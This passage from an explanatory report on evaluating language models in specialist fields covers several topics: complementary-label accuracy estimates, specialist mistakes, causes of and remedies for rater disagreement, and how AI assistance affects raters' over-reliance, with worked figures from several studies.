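Yin and colleagues first tested the method on exam questions with known answers. The table shows a small language model's estimated accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, with the average standard error within a run. For the third column of figures, they added K − 1 complementary labels for every full one and weighted the two estimates as above. The last column shows the model's accuracy on the whole dataset.

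| Test (number of options) | Full labels only | Same number of complementary labels | Both combined | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro, academic subjects (10) | 78.3 ± 2.4 | 77.0 ± 8.0 | 78.0 ± 1.8 | 78.0 |
| MedQA, medical licensing (4) | 92.9 ± 1.5 | 92.7 ± 2.7 | 91.9 ± 1.1 | 92.7 |
| GPQA, graduate science (4) | 64.2 ± 4.4 | 59.2 ± 9.4 | 65.1 ± 3.3 | 59.5 |
| MATH, direct answers (5) | 47.6 ± 2.9 | 48.4 ± 7.7 | 44.9 ± 2.4 | 44.2 |
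| MATH, step-by-step answers (5) | 84.9 ± 2.1 | 80.4 ± 5.0 | 83.9 ± 1.6 | 83.9 |

The first two columns of figures use 300 labels each, or 120 for GPQA. On average, the combined estimate was 1.4 points away from the accuracy on the whole dataset, compared with 1.9 for the full labels alone, a modest gain for several times as many labels. On GPQA the combined estimate was 5.6 points too high, because the full labels overestimated the accuracy and the complementary labels didn't offset this.

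The finance test shows that a "no" carries little information when there are many options. The model had to identify which of 16 industries a Japanese company's financial report came from, and each simulated specialist was an analyst covering one industry. Dividing the 496 reports among the analysts gives about 31 "yes" answers and 465 "no" answers. Estimated accuracy was 19% from the "yes" answers, with a standard error of 7 points, and 11% from the "no" answers, with a standard error of 16 points. In an extended set of 3,269 reports, adding the "no" answers reduced the standard error only from 2.9 points to 2.6.

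The method did better on medical abstracts, where the model had to identify the category of disease. Estimated accuracy was 70.4% with full labels, 68.8% with complementary labels and 69.7% with both, and combining them cut the standard error from 0.96 points to 0.73. For the finance and medical tests, Yin and colleagues report how stable the estimates were but don't compare them with the accuracy on the whole dataset.

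Yin and colleagues also used complementary labels to improve an AI system. The programs ADAS and AFlow search for better ways to use a language model. They propose a workflow, such as having the model list the key medical principles in an abstract before classifying it, then score the workflow on test questions and revise it. The score is normally accuracy on questions with known answers. The researchers used either q or the corrected estimate A instead, and both programs found workflows that beat seven standard hand-designed ones on GPQA, mathematics and medical abstracts.

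This is encouraging, but the main comparison reports whichever of the two scores did better, and the choice of score sometimes mattered a lot. On GPQA, ADAS reached 47.2% accuracy with q and 42.4% with A, while on medical abstracts it reached 61.6% with q and 67.8% with A. The comparison also doesn't show how much better the search would have done with full labels.

Yin and colleagues attribute the GPQA result to noise amplified by the correction, but the correction amplifies real differences between workflows by the same factor, so q and A always rank workflows in the same order on the same questions. The gaps more likely come from luck, or from how the search programs react to the size of a score. Luck could easily have a large effect, because with one "no" for each of the 88 GPQA questions used in the search, the standard error of A for a workflow with 47% accuracy is about 12 points.

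### When a specialist is wrong about her own field

No human specialist took part in any of these tests. Yin and colleagues generated the labels from the known answers, so every "no" was correct. They acknowledge that real experts may give biased or uncertain answers and that experts' fields may overlap. They point to existing methods for learning from imperfect complementary labels.

People make mistakes even with easy complementary labels. Wang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *CLImage*, asked crowd workers to pick, from four labels, one that did *not* describe a small photograph. The workers mistakenly picked the true label between 2.8% and 5.2% of the time, depending on the dataset. They also favoured certain wrong labels, such as "airplane". Choosing specialists at random prevents this bias but does not reduce the mistakes.

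Wang and colleagues then trained image classifiers on these labels. With ten kinds of object, one standard method was 64% accurate when trained on simulated labels and 35% accurate when trained on the workers' labels. The workers' mistakes, though few, were the main cause of this gap.

Accuracy estimates are sensitive to mistakes too. Suppose a share ε of the "no" labels rule out the correct option, and these mistakes are unrelated to whether the model is right. It follows from the derivation above that the estimate will be too low by

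ε(KA − 1).

With four options, a true accuracy of 79% and 4% of the "no" labels wrong, the estimated accuracy falls to about 70%. Specialists would produce that many wrong labels if they said "no" to one in eight of the cases that belong to them. With ten options and the same 4%, the estimate falls to 51%. Collecting more labels doesn't correct this error. If specialists make mistakes only on questions that the model also gets wrong, the estimate is instead 4 points too high.

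Doctors seem likely to err in both directions when judging whether a case belongs to their specialty. *Education Research*, an article on training neurology residents, suggests that disputes between departments arise because physicians wrongly treat unfamiliar cases as beyond their scope. This would produce false "no" answers, but the article doesn't measure the effect. The evidence for false "yes" answers is more direct. In *Medical errors as a result of specialization* (2003), 32 physicians from four branches of internal medicine each worked through four cases. They tended to interpret cases from outside their specialty as belonging to it, and gave higher probabilities to diagnoses within it.

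Specialists who pull cases into their own field would make a model look better than it is. Suppose the model's wrong answers always fall in one neighbouring field, and specialists in that field wrongly claim half of the cases they see. Many of the "no" labels that would have revealed the model's mistakes then go missing. With four options, the model's estimated accuracy based on the remaining "no" labels rises from 79% to 87%, and the false "yes" answers enter the data as full labels. Asking only the specialist whose field the model chose is slightly worse in this case, because she confirms half of the model's mistakes and the model appears to be right almost 90% of the time.

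A trial with doctors could measure both kinds of mistake fairly cheaply by using past cases with a confirmed diagnosis, but it isn't clear that anyone has run one. The nearest later work is about training classifiers. *Embracing Biased Transition Matrices for Complementary-Label Learning with Many Classes* (2026) collects complementary labels from AI annotators and makes some wrong options more likely than others, instead of choosing among them uniformly, to make tasks with as many as 100 classes practical. Wang and colleagues had given up on 100 classes after preliminary tests because existing methods failed even with perfect simulated labels.

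### Answers that belong to two fields

Partitioned supervision is meant for questions whose answer lies in a single field, when nobody knows which one. Yin and colleagues suggest that some open-ended problems can take this form. For example, when a large online service fails, each component's engineers can say whether the bug is in their component. Their answers narrow the search if one component is faulty, but if the bug comes from how two components interact, every engineer can truthfully say that her own component works as designed.

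The same goes for the patient taking an SSRI and an anticoagulant. If the patient starts bleeding, the psychiatrist and the cardiologist may both say the cause falls outside their field, or both may say it falls within their own. Either way the method fails, because it needs exactly one specialist to say yes. The developer could add "drug interaction" as an option and ask a pharmacist about it, but only if someone has already thought of that possibility.

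## What should be done when evaluators disagree?

Even two specialists in the right field may disagree about whether to approve an answer. The developer's next step should depend on why they disagree.

### Four reasons to disagree

When evaluators disagree, one of them may be wrong. In the Humanity's Last Exam question about medicine ampoules, someone who mistakenly applies the rule for vials will disagree with someone who has read the rule for ampoules.

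Evaluators may also disagree because the item is ambiguous. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who typed "Pretend you are a postgresql server", referring to a database program. One model's response described its virtues as a server, while another's contained a command prompt and a question about what came next. Evaluators could reasonably prefer either, depending on what they thought the user wanted.

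Specialists may disagree because they belong to different schools of thought. A lawyer who reads statutes literally and one who reads them in light of their purpose can both work carefully and reach opposite conclusions about the same tax exemption.

Finally, people want different things. Another user in Zhang and colleagues' data asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift and got two answers, one of 356 words and one of 53, and neither length is a mistake.

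Averaging evaluators' ratings treats every disagreement as noise around one true score. If 60% of evaluators prefer answer A to answer B, the reward model learns to score A above B by the same margin, whatever the reason for the split. If the other 40% made a mistake, the margin should be larger. If they wanted a shorter answer, no single margin is right, because A is better for some users and B for others. If they read the question differently, asking the user what they meant may be better than either answer.

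Training then makes the problem worse. With the penalty weight of 0.1 used earlier, a model that started out giving A and B equally often would end up giving A 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer B would hardly ever get it.

### How to tell them apart

The easiest way to find out why raters disagree is to ask each one for a written reason. If two doctors disagree about a dose and one assumed the patient was pregnant, the question was ambiguous. If they cite different pages of the same reference book, someone can check which page applies.

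Having the same rater judge the same item again weeks later also helps explain a disagreement. If she changes her verdict, the cause is unlikely to be her school of thought or her settled taste. Such changes are common in borderline cases. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites a study in which pathologists looked twice at the same breast biopsies. For samples with atypia, meaning abnormal cells that are not cancer, they repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

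Another way to review a disagreement is to show each rater the other's reasons. This should often resolve disagreements caused by mistakes and misreadings, because one rater can see what the other noticed, but those caused by different schools of thought or tastes should mostly remain.

The pattern of agreement across many items gives another clue. If cardiologists agree with each other but not with psychiatrists, one group is probably judging outside its field. In the study of empathic replies, specialists similarly agreed with each other much more than with the crowd. If the cardiologists split into the same groups on question after question, those groups probably belong to different schools of thought. But a misconception shared by half the profession would produce the same pattern.

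Sorting disagreements by cause itself requires judgement. In Zhang and colleagues' study, three researchers independently assigned causes to 50 split pairs from each of two datasets and agreed only moderately (kappas of 0.59 and 0.58).

### How much specialists disagree

HealthBench, OpenAI's 2025 test of medical answers, includes physicians' verdicts on whether an answer met a given criterion, such as asking for missing context. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these verdicts, given by 186 physicians on 29,511 cases. Nearly all cases had verdicts from exactly two physicians, and the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

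The 77.5% agreement rate overstates how consistently the physicians judged, because much of that agreement would be expected by chance. They marked the criterion as met 77% of the time, and two people who did so at random would agree in about 65% of cases. Correcting for this gives a kappa of roughly 0.36. HealthBench reports agreement between physicians of 55% to 75%, evidently using a different measure.

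Little of the disagreement came from some physicians grading more harshly than others, which accounted for 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, the individual physician's reaction to it, or chance. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians reduced the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

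Missing information mattered more. Other physicians had tagged some of the questions by what was uncertain about them. Graders disagreed on 28.0% of cases when the question was ambiguous or lacked context, 13.4% when only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% when nothing was. Perhaps physicians who don't know the right treatment can still agree that a good answer should admit the doubt. Better-written questions should therefore reduce disagreement, though not by much, because the tags explain only about 3% of the variation in it.

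Borgohain and Mariathas found no sign that physicians agreed more when judging within their own specialty. But they had to guess each physician's specialty from the questions that physician had graded, so the test could easily have missed a real effect.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of professional work, gave graders much more time. People from the relevant occupation compared unlabelled pieces of work by models and by experienced professionals on 220 tasks, and each comparison took over an hour on average. The researchers scored a verdict H as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is then

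1 − |H₁ − H₂|,

which averaged 70.8%. Two graders tossing coins would score 50%. Agreement was higher for weaker models, whose work was easier to tell apart from a professional's.

The researchers also asked other professionals in the same occupation to rate how bad GPT-5's failures were in comparisons it had lost. In 23% of the ratings, the new grader said the model's work was better. The true rate of reversal could be higher, because the rating options made it fairly obvious that the model had already lost.

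Agreement also seems to vary widely by field. Dorm and Vesterbacka (2026), in *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science*, had three biomedical experts with doctorates check whether AI answers stated, contradicted or failed to address certain claims. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read on the same scale as kappa, was 0.75 on sepsis, 0.52 on cardiology, 0.23 on neuroimmunology and 0.20 on immunology.

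These figures are shaky. The comparison covered 154 claims from answers to 22 questions, and the immunology figure rests on 16 claims, probably from two or three questions. All three experts labelled the same answers, so some of them were probably working outside their field. Redpine, which sells AI systems access to scientific papers, ran the study to evaluate its own product. But it had set minimum levels of agreement in advance, and when the experts did not reach them, it declined to call its AI judge adequate. The low agreement is still surprising, because checking whether a text makes a certain claim should be easier than checking whether the claim is true.

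Even when experts rate the same answers, their agreement depends on what they are judging. In *Developing and evaluating a chatbot to support maternal health care*, Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026) asked three maternal health experts to rate 59 answers from a chatbot for pregnant women in India. Weighted kappa was 0.45 for correctness and 0.14 for communication, which covered readability and tone. The gap between the kappas exaggerates how far apart the experts were on communication. On a three-point scale, each expert's score differed from the average of the others by 0.41 points for communication and 0.27 for correctness.

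### Why one specialist's verdict is not a gold label

Suppose that every GDPval comparison has a right answer, and that each grader finds it with probability a, independently of the others. Ignoring ties, two graders agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

For this to equal 70.8%, a must be about 82%. A judge who was always right would therefore agree with any one grader only 82% of the time, and a developer who treated that grader's verdicts as correct would count the other 18% as the judge's mistakes. The same calculation for HealthBench gives 87%.

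If specialists tend to make the same mistakes, their real accuracy is lower than this. If they disagree over taste, there may be no right answer. In either case, a specialist's verdict is evidence about the answer, and its strength depends on the field and the question.

### Settling the disagreement

The usual remedy is adjudication, in which a senior specialist decides the cases where two others disagree. If all three are right 82% of the time and err independently, the final verdict is right 91% of the time. A majority vote of three is equally accurate, but adjudication takes about 2.3 verdicts per answer instead of 3 because the adjudicator sees only the disputed cases. An adjudicator who is right 95% of the time raises the accuracy of the final verdict to 95%.

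An adjudicator can't help when the first two specialists make the same mistake, which happens on about 3% of answers here. Adjudication is also a poor fit for disputes between schools of thought. The senior lawyer belongs to a school too, and her ruling records a single answer where the profession is divided. If she adjudicates every dispute, the data will look very consistent, and the division will be harder to notice later.

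In deliberation, raters explain their judgments to each other and then judge again. This suits disagreements caused by mistakes or ambiguous items, and it can reveal that raters are applying different standards. Jha and colleagues report that neither the medical nor the technical experts on their chatbot project knew at first which criteria a good answer should meet. The criteria emerged as the experts discussed early versions of the chatbot.

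An early version of their AI judge had also marked advice as incorrect when it followed Indian guidelines. The developers gave the judge the relevant passages and told it to check whether those passages supported the answer, instead of relying on what it had learned in training. Its verdicts then came closer to what the experts wanted. A human specialist trained in another country could make the same mistake, and naming the applicable guideline in the instructions might prevent the dispute.

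However, raters who have talked to each other no longer provide independent evidence. The more junior rater may give way out of politeness, making the agreement look stronger than it is. Raters should therefore record their own verdicts before the discussion, and the developer should keep the verdicts from both before and after it.

Another option is to give more weight to raters who have shown that they judge well. OpenAI chose most of GDPval's task reviewers from the professionals who had written the best tasks, and promoted the most skilled reviewers to lead reviewer. Having written good tasks is better evidence of judgment than a job title, although writing a task and judging one are different skills. Weighting could still help when raters are about equally strict, as the physicians in HealthBench were, because they can still differ in how often they are right.

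Weighting evaluators by skill is also risky when they belong to different schools of thought. A test with gold labels will favour evaluators from the same school as whoever wrote the answers. Methods like Dawid and Skene's, which estimate each evaluator's reliability from their agreement with the others, will tend to rate those in the minority as less reliable.

### Keeping the disagreement

A developer can also keep every evaluator's verdict instead of combining them into one. In testing, the developer can then separate answers that nearly all specialists reject from answers that a minority would defend.

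Determining whether a profession is divided or one evaluator made a mistake takes more verdicts than developers usually collect. Two specialists chosen at random will disagree 18% of the time even if 90% of their profession would approve the answer, and 50% of the time if opinion is evenly divided, so one disagreement isn't enough to distinguish the two cases. Ten verdicts usually would be, but many fields don't have ten specialists available.

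In training, keeping the disagreement requires a different kind of reward model. Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets of human preferences, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. Strong preferences in both directions were rarer, at 11% and 15% of all pairs. The researchers then looked for causes in a sample of the split pairs, allowing more than one cause per pair:

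| Cause of the split | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

On this evidence, most disagreements come from ambiguity and taste. But the people who assigned the causes were language-technology researchers, who could spot errors only in subjects they knew. If a long answer contained a wrong drug dose, they could easily have recorded the disagreement as one about length. The reported share of disagreements caused by errors is therefore probably too low, and the undercount would matter more in specialist fields than in everyday chat.

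Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models could not tell pairs of answers that split the raters from pairs on which the raters agreed. They measured the chance that a model rates a random split pair as more divisive than a random agreed pair. Guessing gives 0.5, and Bradley–Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Training on every rater's verdict instead of the majority's made no real difference, because the model still gave each answer only one number.

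Their alternative gives each answer a bell curve of possible rewards. A rater's preference between answers A and B depends on the difference between a reward drawn from A's curve and one drawn from B's. A difference of less than 0.5 points in either direction counts as a tie, up to 1.5 points as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong one. Training adjusts each curve's mean and standard deviation until the predicted shares of ties, slight preferences and strong preferences match the raters' judgments. A pair is likely to be divisive when the means are close and the curves are wide.

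This model picked the preferred answer as often as the standard ones did, and its score for detecting disagreement between evaluators rose to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2. Another version, which predicted the full distribution of ratings from one to five, reached 0.65 on HelpSteer2. These are modest results from 2024, obtained with a small model that is now long out of date. They show that a model can learn to detect some disagreement, but a developer who deleted every pair that these models flagged would lose many good ones.

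REALM, the 2026 method described earlier, treats disagreement differently by learning a reliability score for each rater. That makes sense if dissenters are mistaken, but it would presumably also lower the score of a careful rater with unusual tastes.

### Choosing whose verdict counts

If 40% of raters object to an answer, a developer needs to know who they are before deciding whether to act on the objection. They could be cardiologists, for example, or people who dislike the answer's formatting. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) therefore ask developers to choose openly whose judgement should count, and in what proportion.

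Their system works as follows:

1. Train a model to predict how each individual rater in a dataset would judge a new item.
2. Specify a jury, for example six men and six women, or a certain number of seats for people of each political affiliation.
3. Draw raters at random to fill the seats, predict each one's verdict and average them.
4. Repeat the draw many times and take the median of the averages.

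The developer can also see how each simulated juror voted, and find the smallest change in the jury that would reverse the result.

Gordon and colleagues tested this on abusive online comments. Eighteen online community moderators each designed a jury, and these juries changed 14% of the classifications. Compared with the original dataset's raters, the juries had 2.9 times the share of non-white members and 31.5 times the share of non-binary members. The system's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by an average of 0.62 points, compared with 1.05 for a standard classifier.

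The jury's makeup could also depend on the subject. Gordon and colleagues suggest adding religious groups when a comment is about religion, and a developer could reserve seats for cardiologists when an answer is about the heart. But the system would only be predicting a cardiologist's verdict from her past ones. If she has judged 50 answers, it may learn that she dislikes overconfident prose, but it will not learn cardiology. For questions of fact, a developer should use the jury to decide which real specialists to ask.

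Choosing a jury is more appropriate when people want different things than when they disagree about facts. If the jury is deciding whether a comment is abusive, it makes sense to give more seats to the people the comment targets, because the answer depends partly on how it affects them. But whether two drugs interact doesn't depend on who is on the jury, and a developer who can choose the jury can pick members who will give the answer the developer wants.

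### When nobody on the team knows the field

These remedies all require somebody to decide which specialist to believe, or at least what kind of dispute the specialists are having. Goldman (2001) asked in *Experts* how a layperson can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He considered five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

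A layperson usually can't check the arguments directly. Goldman suggests that she can still notice if one expert answers every objection while the other leaves some unanswered, but he warns against confusing this with polish. In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, Levy (2024) doubts that a layperson can tell the two apart, and expects a well-prepared debater to beat a real expert who is not also a skilled debater. The evidence that raters trust a confident tone supports him. Written replies with citations should help a little, because a developer can check whether a cited statute exists even if she can't interpret it.

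Agreement from other experts is worth only as much as their independence. Suppose that one expert endorses a claim and a second agrees. The second opinion multiplies the odds that the claim is true by

P(second agrees | claim true) / P(second agrees | claim false),

where both probabilities take the first expert's endorsement as given. If the second expert would agree 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% when it is false, the odds triple. If she would agree 90% of the time either way, her opinion adds nothing. This is why Goldman gives no extra weight to a guru's devoted followers, however many there are.

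Levy replies that judging independence takes expertise too. Scientists rightly rely on each other, and only somebody who knows the field can tell when they do so too much. This objection is strong when applied to a member of the public reading about climate science, but weaker for a developer, who can hire specialists from different institutions and collect their verdicts separately. Even then, the developer can't remove the influence of a textbook they all studied.

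Credentials are easy to check, but they rest on the judgement of other experts, so relying on them means trusting those experts too. A layperson can often assess experts' interests more easily. Goldman cites research on new cancer drugs in which 38% of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of studies sponsored by drug companies. He also mentions expert witnesses, whose future work depends on pleasing the side that hires them. Raters who rely on one AI company for their income are in a similar position, so they should be paid the same whichever way they decide.

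Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence of which expert to trust. Only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can check the prediction on the day. Similarly, a developer can record specialists' verdicts on open legal questions and compare them with later court rulings. This is harder in medicine, because a patient may recover despite bad advice.

Levy concludes more broadly that Goldman's criteria can only extend trust from sources people already trust to new ones. A developer who trusts a country's bar association can use it to find reliable lawyers, but the criteria would help her little in a field where she has no reason to trust any institution.

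Suppose, then, that two Portuguese tax lawyers disagree about a model's answer on foreign pensions, and nobody on the developer's team knows Portuguese tax. The team could do the following:

1. Ask each lawyer, separately, for the facts she assumed and the provisions she relied on. If they assumed different facts, add the missing ones to the question and ask again.
2. Give each lawyer the other's reasons. If one of them withdraws, record why.
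3. If neither does, ask both what they agree on and what would settle the matter. A recent ruling that one of them had missed might be enough.
4. Send the question to three more lawyers from different firms, without telling them about the dispute.
5. If the split remains, ask whether the opposing view is one that a competent colleague could hold.

If each lawyer is independently right 82% of the time, and all three newcomers take the same side, that side has about a 99% chance of being right. If they split two to one, the chance is only 82%, the same as if the team had asked a single lawyer instead of five. If most of them say that both readings are respectable, the team should stop trying to choose between them and reward answers that explain both. If they can't agree on that either, the team should mark the item as disputed and leave it out of the training data.

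## Can AI assistance let a rater judge outside their field?

A developer who can't find enough Portuguese tax lawyers might give an ordinary rater an AI assistant instead. The assistant can explain the terms, look up the statute and give its own verdict on the answer. The danger is over-reliance, where the rater accepts the assistant's verdict even when it is wrong. AI judges from competing companies make many of the same errors, so the assistant may well approve the answers that the rater should reject.

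### Chatting with an unreliable model

A 2022 trial by Bowman and colleagues gave early grounds for optimism. Participants answered hard four-option questions while chatting with a language model that often made mistakes. Some got exam questions on specialised subjects, and others had five minutes to answer a question about a 5,000-word story, too little time to read it.

| Who answered | Exam questions | Story questions |
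|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model alone, best method tried | 66% | 67% |
| Person with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (earlier estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People working with the model beat both the model and their own unaided scores. But the figures for people come from only four participants per task. The researchers excluded a fifth participant from each task because the experiment needed people who knew less than the model, and these participants had scored 84% and 89% unaided. Participants also learned the correct answer after every question, so they could find out which tactics worked. On the exam questions, their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, more than their accuracy did, and they sometimes believed false claims that sounded plausible.

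Participants thought that cross-examining the model had helped. They asked it for single facts before asking about the whole question, and restarted the conversation to see whether it would give the same answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and suggest that participants may simply have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Participants sent more messages on the exam questions they got wrong, an average of 5.6 against 4.5 on those they got right. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6.

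Hard questions probably also lead to longer conversations, so the message counts don't prove this. But simple arithmetic shows that the strategy would have been enough. Someone who knows 43% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 57% on four-option questions, as the unaided participants did. If that person instead copies the model whenever they don't know, they will score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = 0.755,

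and the participants scored 75.4%. The sum assumes that people can tell which answers they know and that the model does equally well on the others, which is generous. For the story questions it gives 72%, about five points too low. There, participants could search the story for whatever the model had mentioned, and the length of the conversation made no difference to accuracy.

Suppose a person answers the questions they know and uses the model's answers for the rest. If they know a share k of the answers and the model gets a share m right, they score k + (1 − k)m. For a rater far outside their field, k is close to zero, so they will do about as well as the model alone.

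### When people have little to add

Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions that most people know nothing about, in contract law, evidence law, medicine and an invented language called Lojban. Each question had two options. The models, both now long out of date, were OpenAI's GPT-4 and, for the conversations in the first study, apparently the weaker GPT-3.5.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions by making a guess, chatting with the model and then answering again. The model's answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions, and participants knew it was right most of the time. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the model gave.

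The participants resisted only 72 of the model's 192 wrong answers, or 38%, which is worse than tossing a coin. In 20 of those 72 cases, the model had switched to the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself, pieced together the right answer from what it told them, or both. Noticing a contradiction doesn't require knowledge of law or medicine, so a layperson can contribute this way, but it won't work when the model is wrong without contradicting itself.

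Half of the participants also read AI-written arguments for both options before the conversation. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that was not significant in the planned statistical test. They did better than the others when the model was wrong, but the researchers had not planned that comparison, so it needs repeating. Still, it makes sense that people defer less to the model after reading a decent case for the other side.

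People in the second study had much more time and money. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, for $17.50 a question. They read GPT-4's answer and its explanation, which were again right 75% of the time, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. For half of them, GPT-4 also wrote a list of things to look up. The freelancers scored 73% with the list and 74% without it. Specialists thought only about 40% of the items on the lists were likely to help.

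Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answer, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answer. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer lowered the others' scores, but 20 minutes of checking did not improve that answer on average.

The research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when the answer was wrong. Offering the last 39 participants $15 for each correct answer did not eliminate this effect. A wrong answer about evidence law usually contains several true statements, and people may have counted each one they confirmed as support for the conclusion.

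### Giving people only what the AI is unsure about

In these studies people judged every question, including the many that the model had right. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind, whose raters checked 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, tried giving people only the hard ones. They built an AI fact-checker that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, reasons about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and took the most common verdict. They used the share of valid runs that agreed with that verdict as the AI's confidence.

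The AI was right 87.7% of the time, and a majority vote of the human raters 80.6%. A developer choosing between them would pick the AI. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the human majority 71.3%. Using the human verdict on those sentences and the AI's on the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The gain is the share of items that people take over, multiplied by their lead on those items:

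(280 / 1918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 points.

Dividing the work this way can't correct errors the AI makes confidently. The figures imply that 125 of the AI's 236 errors were among the 1,638 sentences left to the AI, so even perfect raters would have raised overall accuracy only to 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they used to measure the result, so the gain would probably be a little smaller on new ones.

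For a broad model, the AI's confidence would have to be reliable in every field. If the AI is as confident about Portuguese tax as about British tax but wrong much more often, no person will ever review the Portuguese errors.

### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain and colleagues next tested nine ways of helping people with the uncertain sentences. Separate groups of raters saw different parts of the AI's output, and another group saw none of it. The table gives individual raters' accuracy on the 280 sentences. The 45% is calculated from the other figures in its row.

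| What raters saw | AI's verdict was right | AI's verdict was wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71% | 62% | 67% |
| Search results and quotations | 79% | 64% | 73% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 70% |

The full output helped raters most when the AI was right and did the most harm when it was wrong. On sentences the AI got wrong, raters who saw its reasoning and verdict did worse than chance, even though the screen warned them that the verdict could be wrong. Neither a fairly accurate confidence score nor a bonus that doubled raters' pay if they got 80% right prevented this.

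Search results and quotations were the only form of help that significantly raised accuracy overall. They raised accuracy when the AI was right and didn't lower it when the AI was wrong, presumably because a rater who reads a quotation still has to decide what follows from it. The researchers then collected enough ratings with this kind of help to take majority votes. The majority was right on 84.5% of the uncertain sentences, which brought the combined accuracy to 91.3%.

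Over-reliance can also distort a test of an AI without anyone noticing. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 crowd workers label excerpts from community conversations by theme. When workers had no help, their majority labels overlapped with GPT-4's by 40%. When they saw GPT-4's suggestions first, the overlap rose to between 81% and 87%, depending on how the screen presented the suggestions. Measured against these new labels, GPT-4's score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1, though its own labels had not changed.

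The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 excerpts to 19 out of 200, a change large enough to alter what a reader would conclude about the community. Some of the suggestions may have been improvements, since themes are a matter of interpretation. But if a developer shows raters a model's verdicts and then uses their ratings to test that model, the test partly compares the model with itself.

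### Why the help stopped helping

The 91.3% partly reflects practice, because people from earlier rounds could join that one. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool, unassisted individuals were right on 74.1% of the uncertain sentences, up from 67.3%. This gain from practice was slightly larger than the earlier group's gain from seeing quotations. Combined accuracy was now 90.3% with unassisted raters and 90.5% with raters who saw the evidence, so the evidence made no real difference.

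The full output with a confidence score now reduced individual accuracy on those sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. The raters had improved, but the AI was still right on only 60.5% of the sentences, so deferring to it lowered their accuracy more than before.

The study doesn't show why the quotations stopped helping. The most likely reason is that they had saved raters the work of searching, and practised raters can find the same pages without help. If so, this kind of assistance substitutes for skill at looking things up, which most people can learn in a few hours, but is a much weaker substitute for knowing cardiology.

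Like the practised raters, a specialist judging in her own field is better than the AI on the items it finds hard, so showing her its verdict may make her judgments less accurate. It would be safer to have her record her verdict before she sees the AI's.

### What the rater has to add

A person can improve on an AI only by knowing or noticing something that it doesn't. Suppose the AI's verdicts are right with probability m. The rater overturns a share u of the right verdicts and corrects a share c of the wrong ones. The accuracy of the final verdicts is

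m(1 − u) + (1 − m)c,

which is higher than m only if

c / u > m / (1 − m).

The left side is a ratio that measures how much more often the rater disagrees with the AI when it is wrong than when it is right. If the rater's objections are unrelated to whether the AI is right, the ratio is 1, and the rater lowers the accuracy of any AI that is right more than half the time. The table shows the calculation for the two sets of experiments. The 18% follows from the first study's overall accuracy.

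| Raters and items | AI right (m) | Wrong verdicts corrected (c) | Right verdicts overturned (u) | Ratio | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Confirmation bias*, first study | 75% | 38% | 18% | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| Jain and colleagues, uncertain sentences, no help | 60.5% | 61.5% | 28.7% | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| The same sentences, with quotations | 60.5% | 64.0% | 20.7% | 3.1 | 1.5 |

By this measure, the unassisted raters in the DeepMind study were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones than the people who chatted about contract law. They improved on the AI because they judged only items where the AI was weak. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, a rater would need a ratio of 19.

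Raters outside their field can meet the condition for some kinds of error. They can notice that an answer contradicts itself, that it leaves half of the question unanswered, or that the quotation beneath a claim is about something else. They could probably judge most of the sentences in the DeepMind study. One example in the paper is that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilisers for algae, which anybody can check against a good source.

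They are much less likely to meet it when they need expertise to know which evidence matters. In the dispute over opened medicine ampoules, a quotation from the pharmacy regulator's slides would probably have led a layperson to the wrong answer. Good sources would support each line of the plan that combined an SSRI with an anticoagulant, but a list of quotations supporting an answer's claims won't reveal a missing warning.

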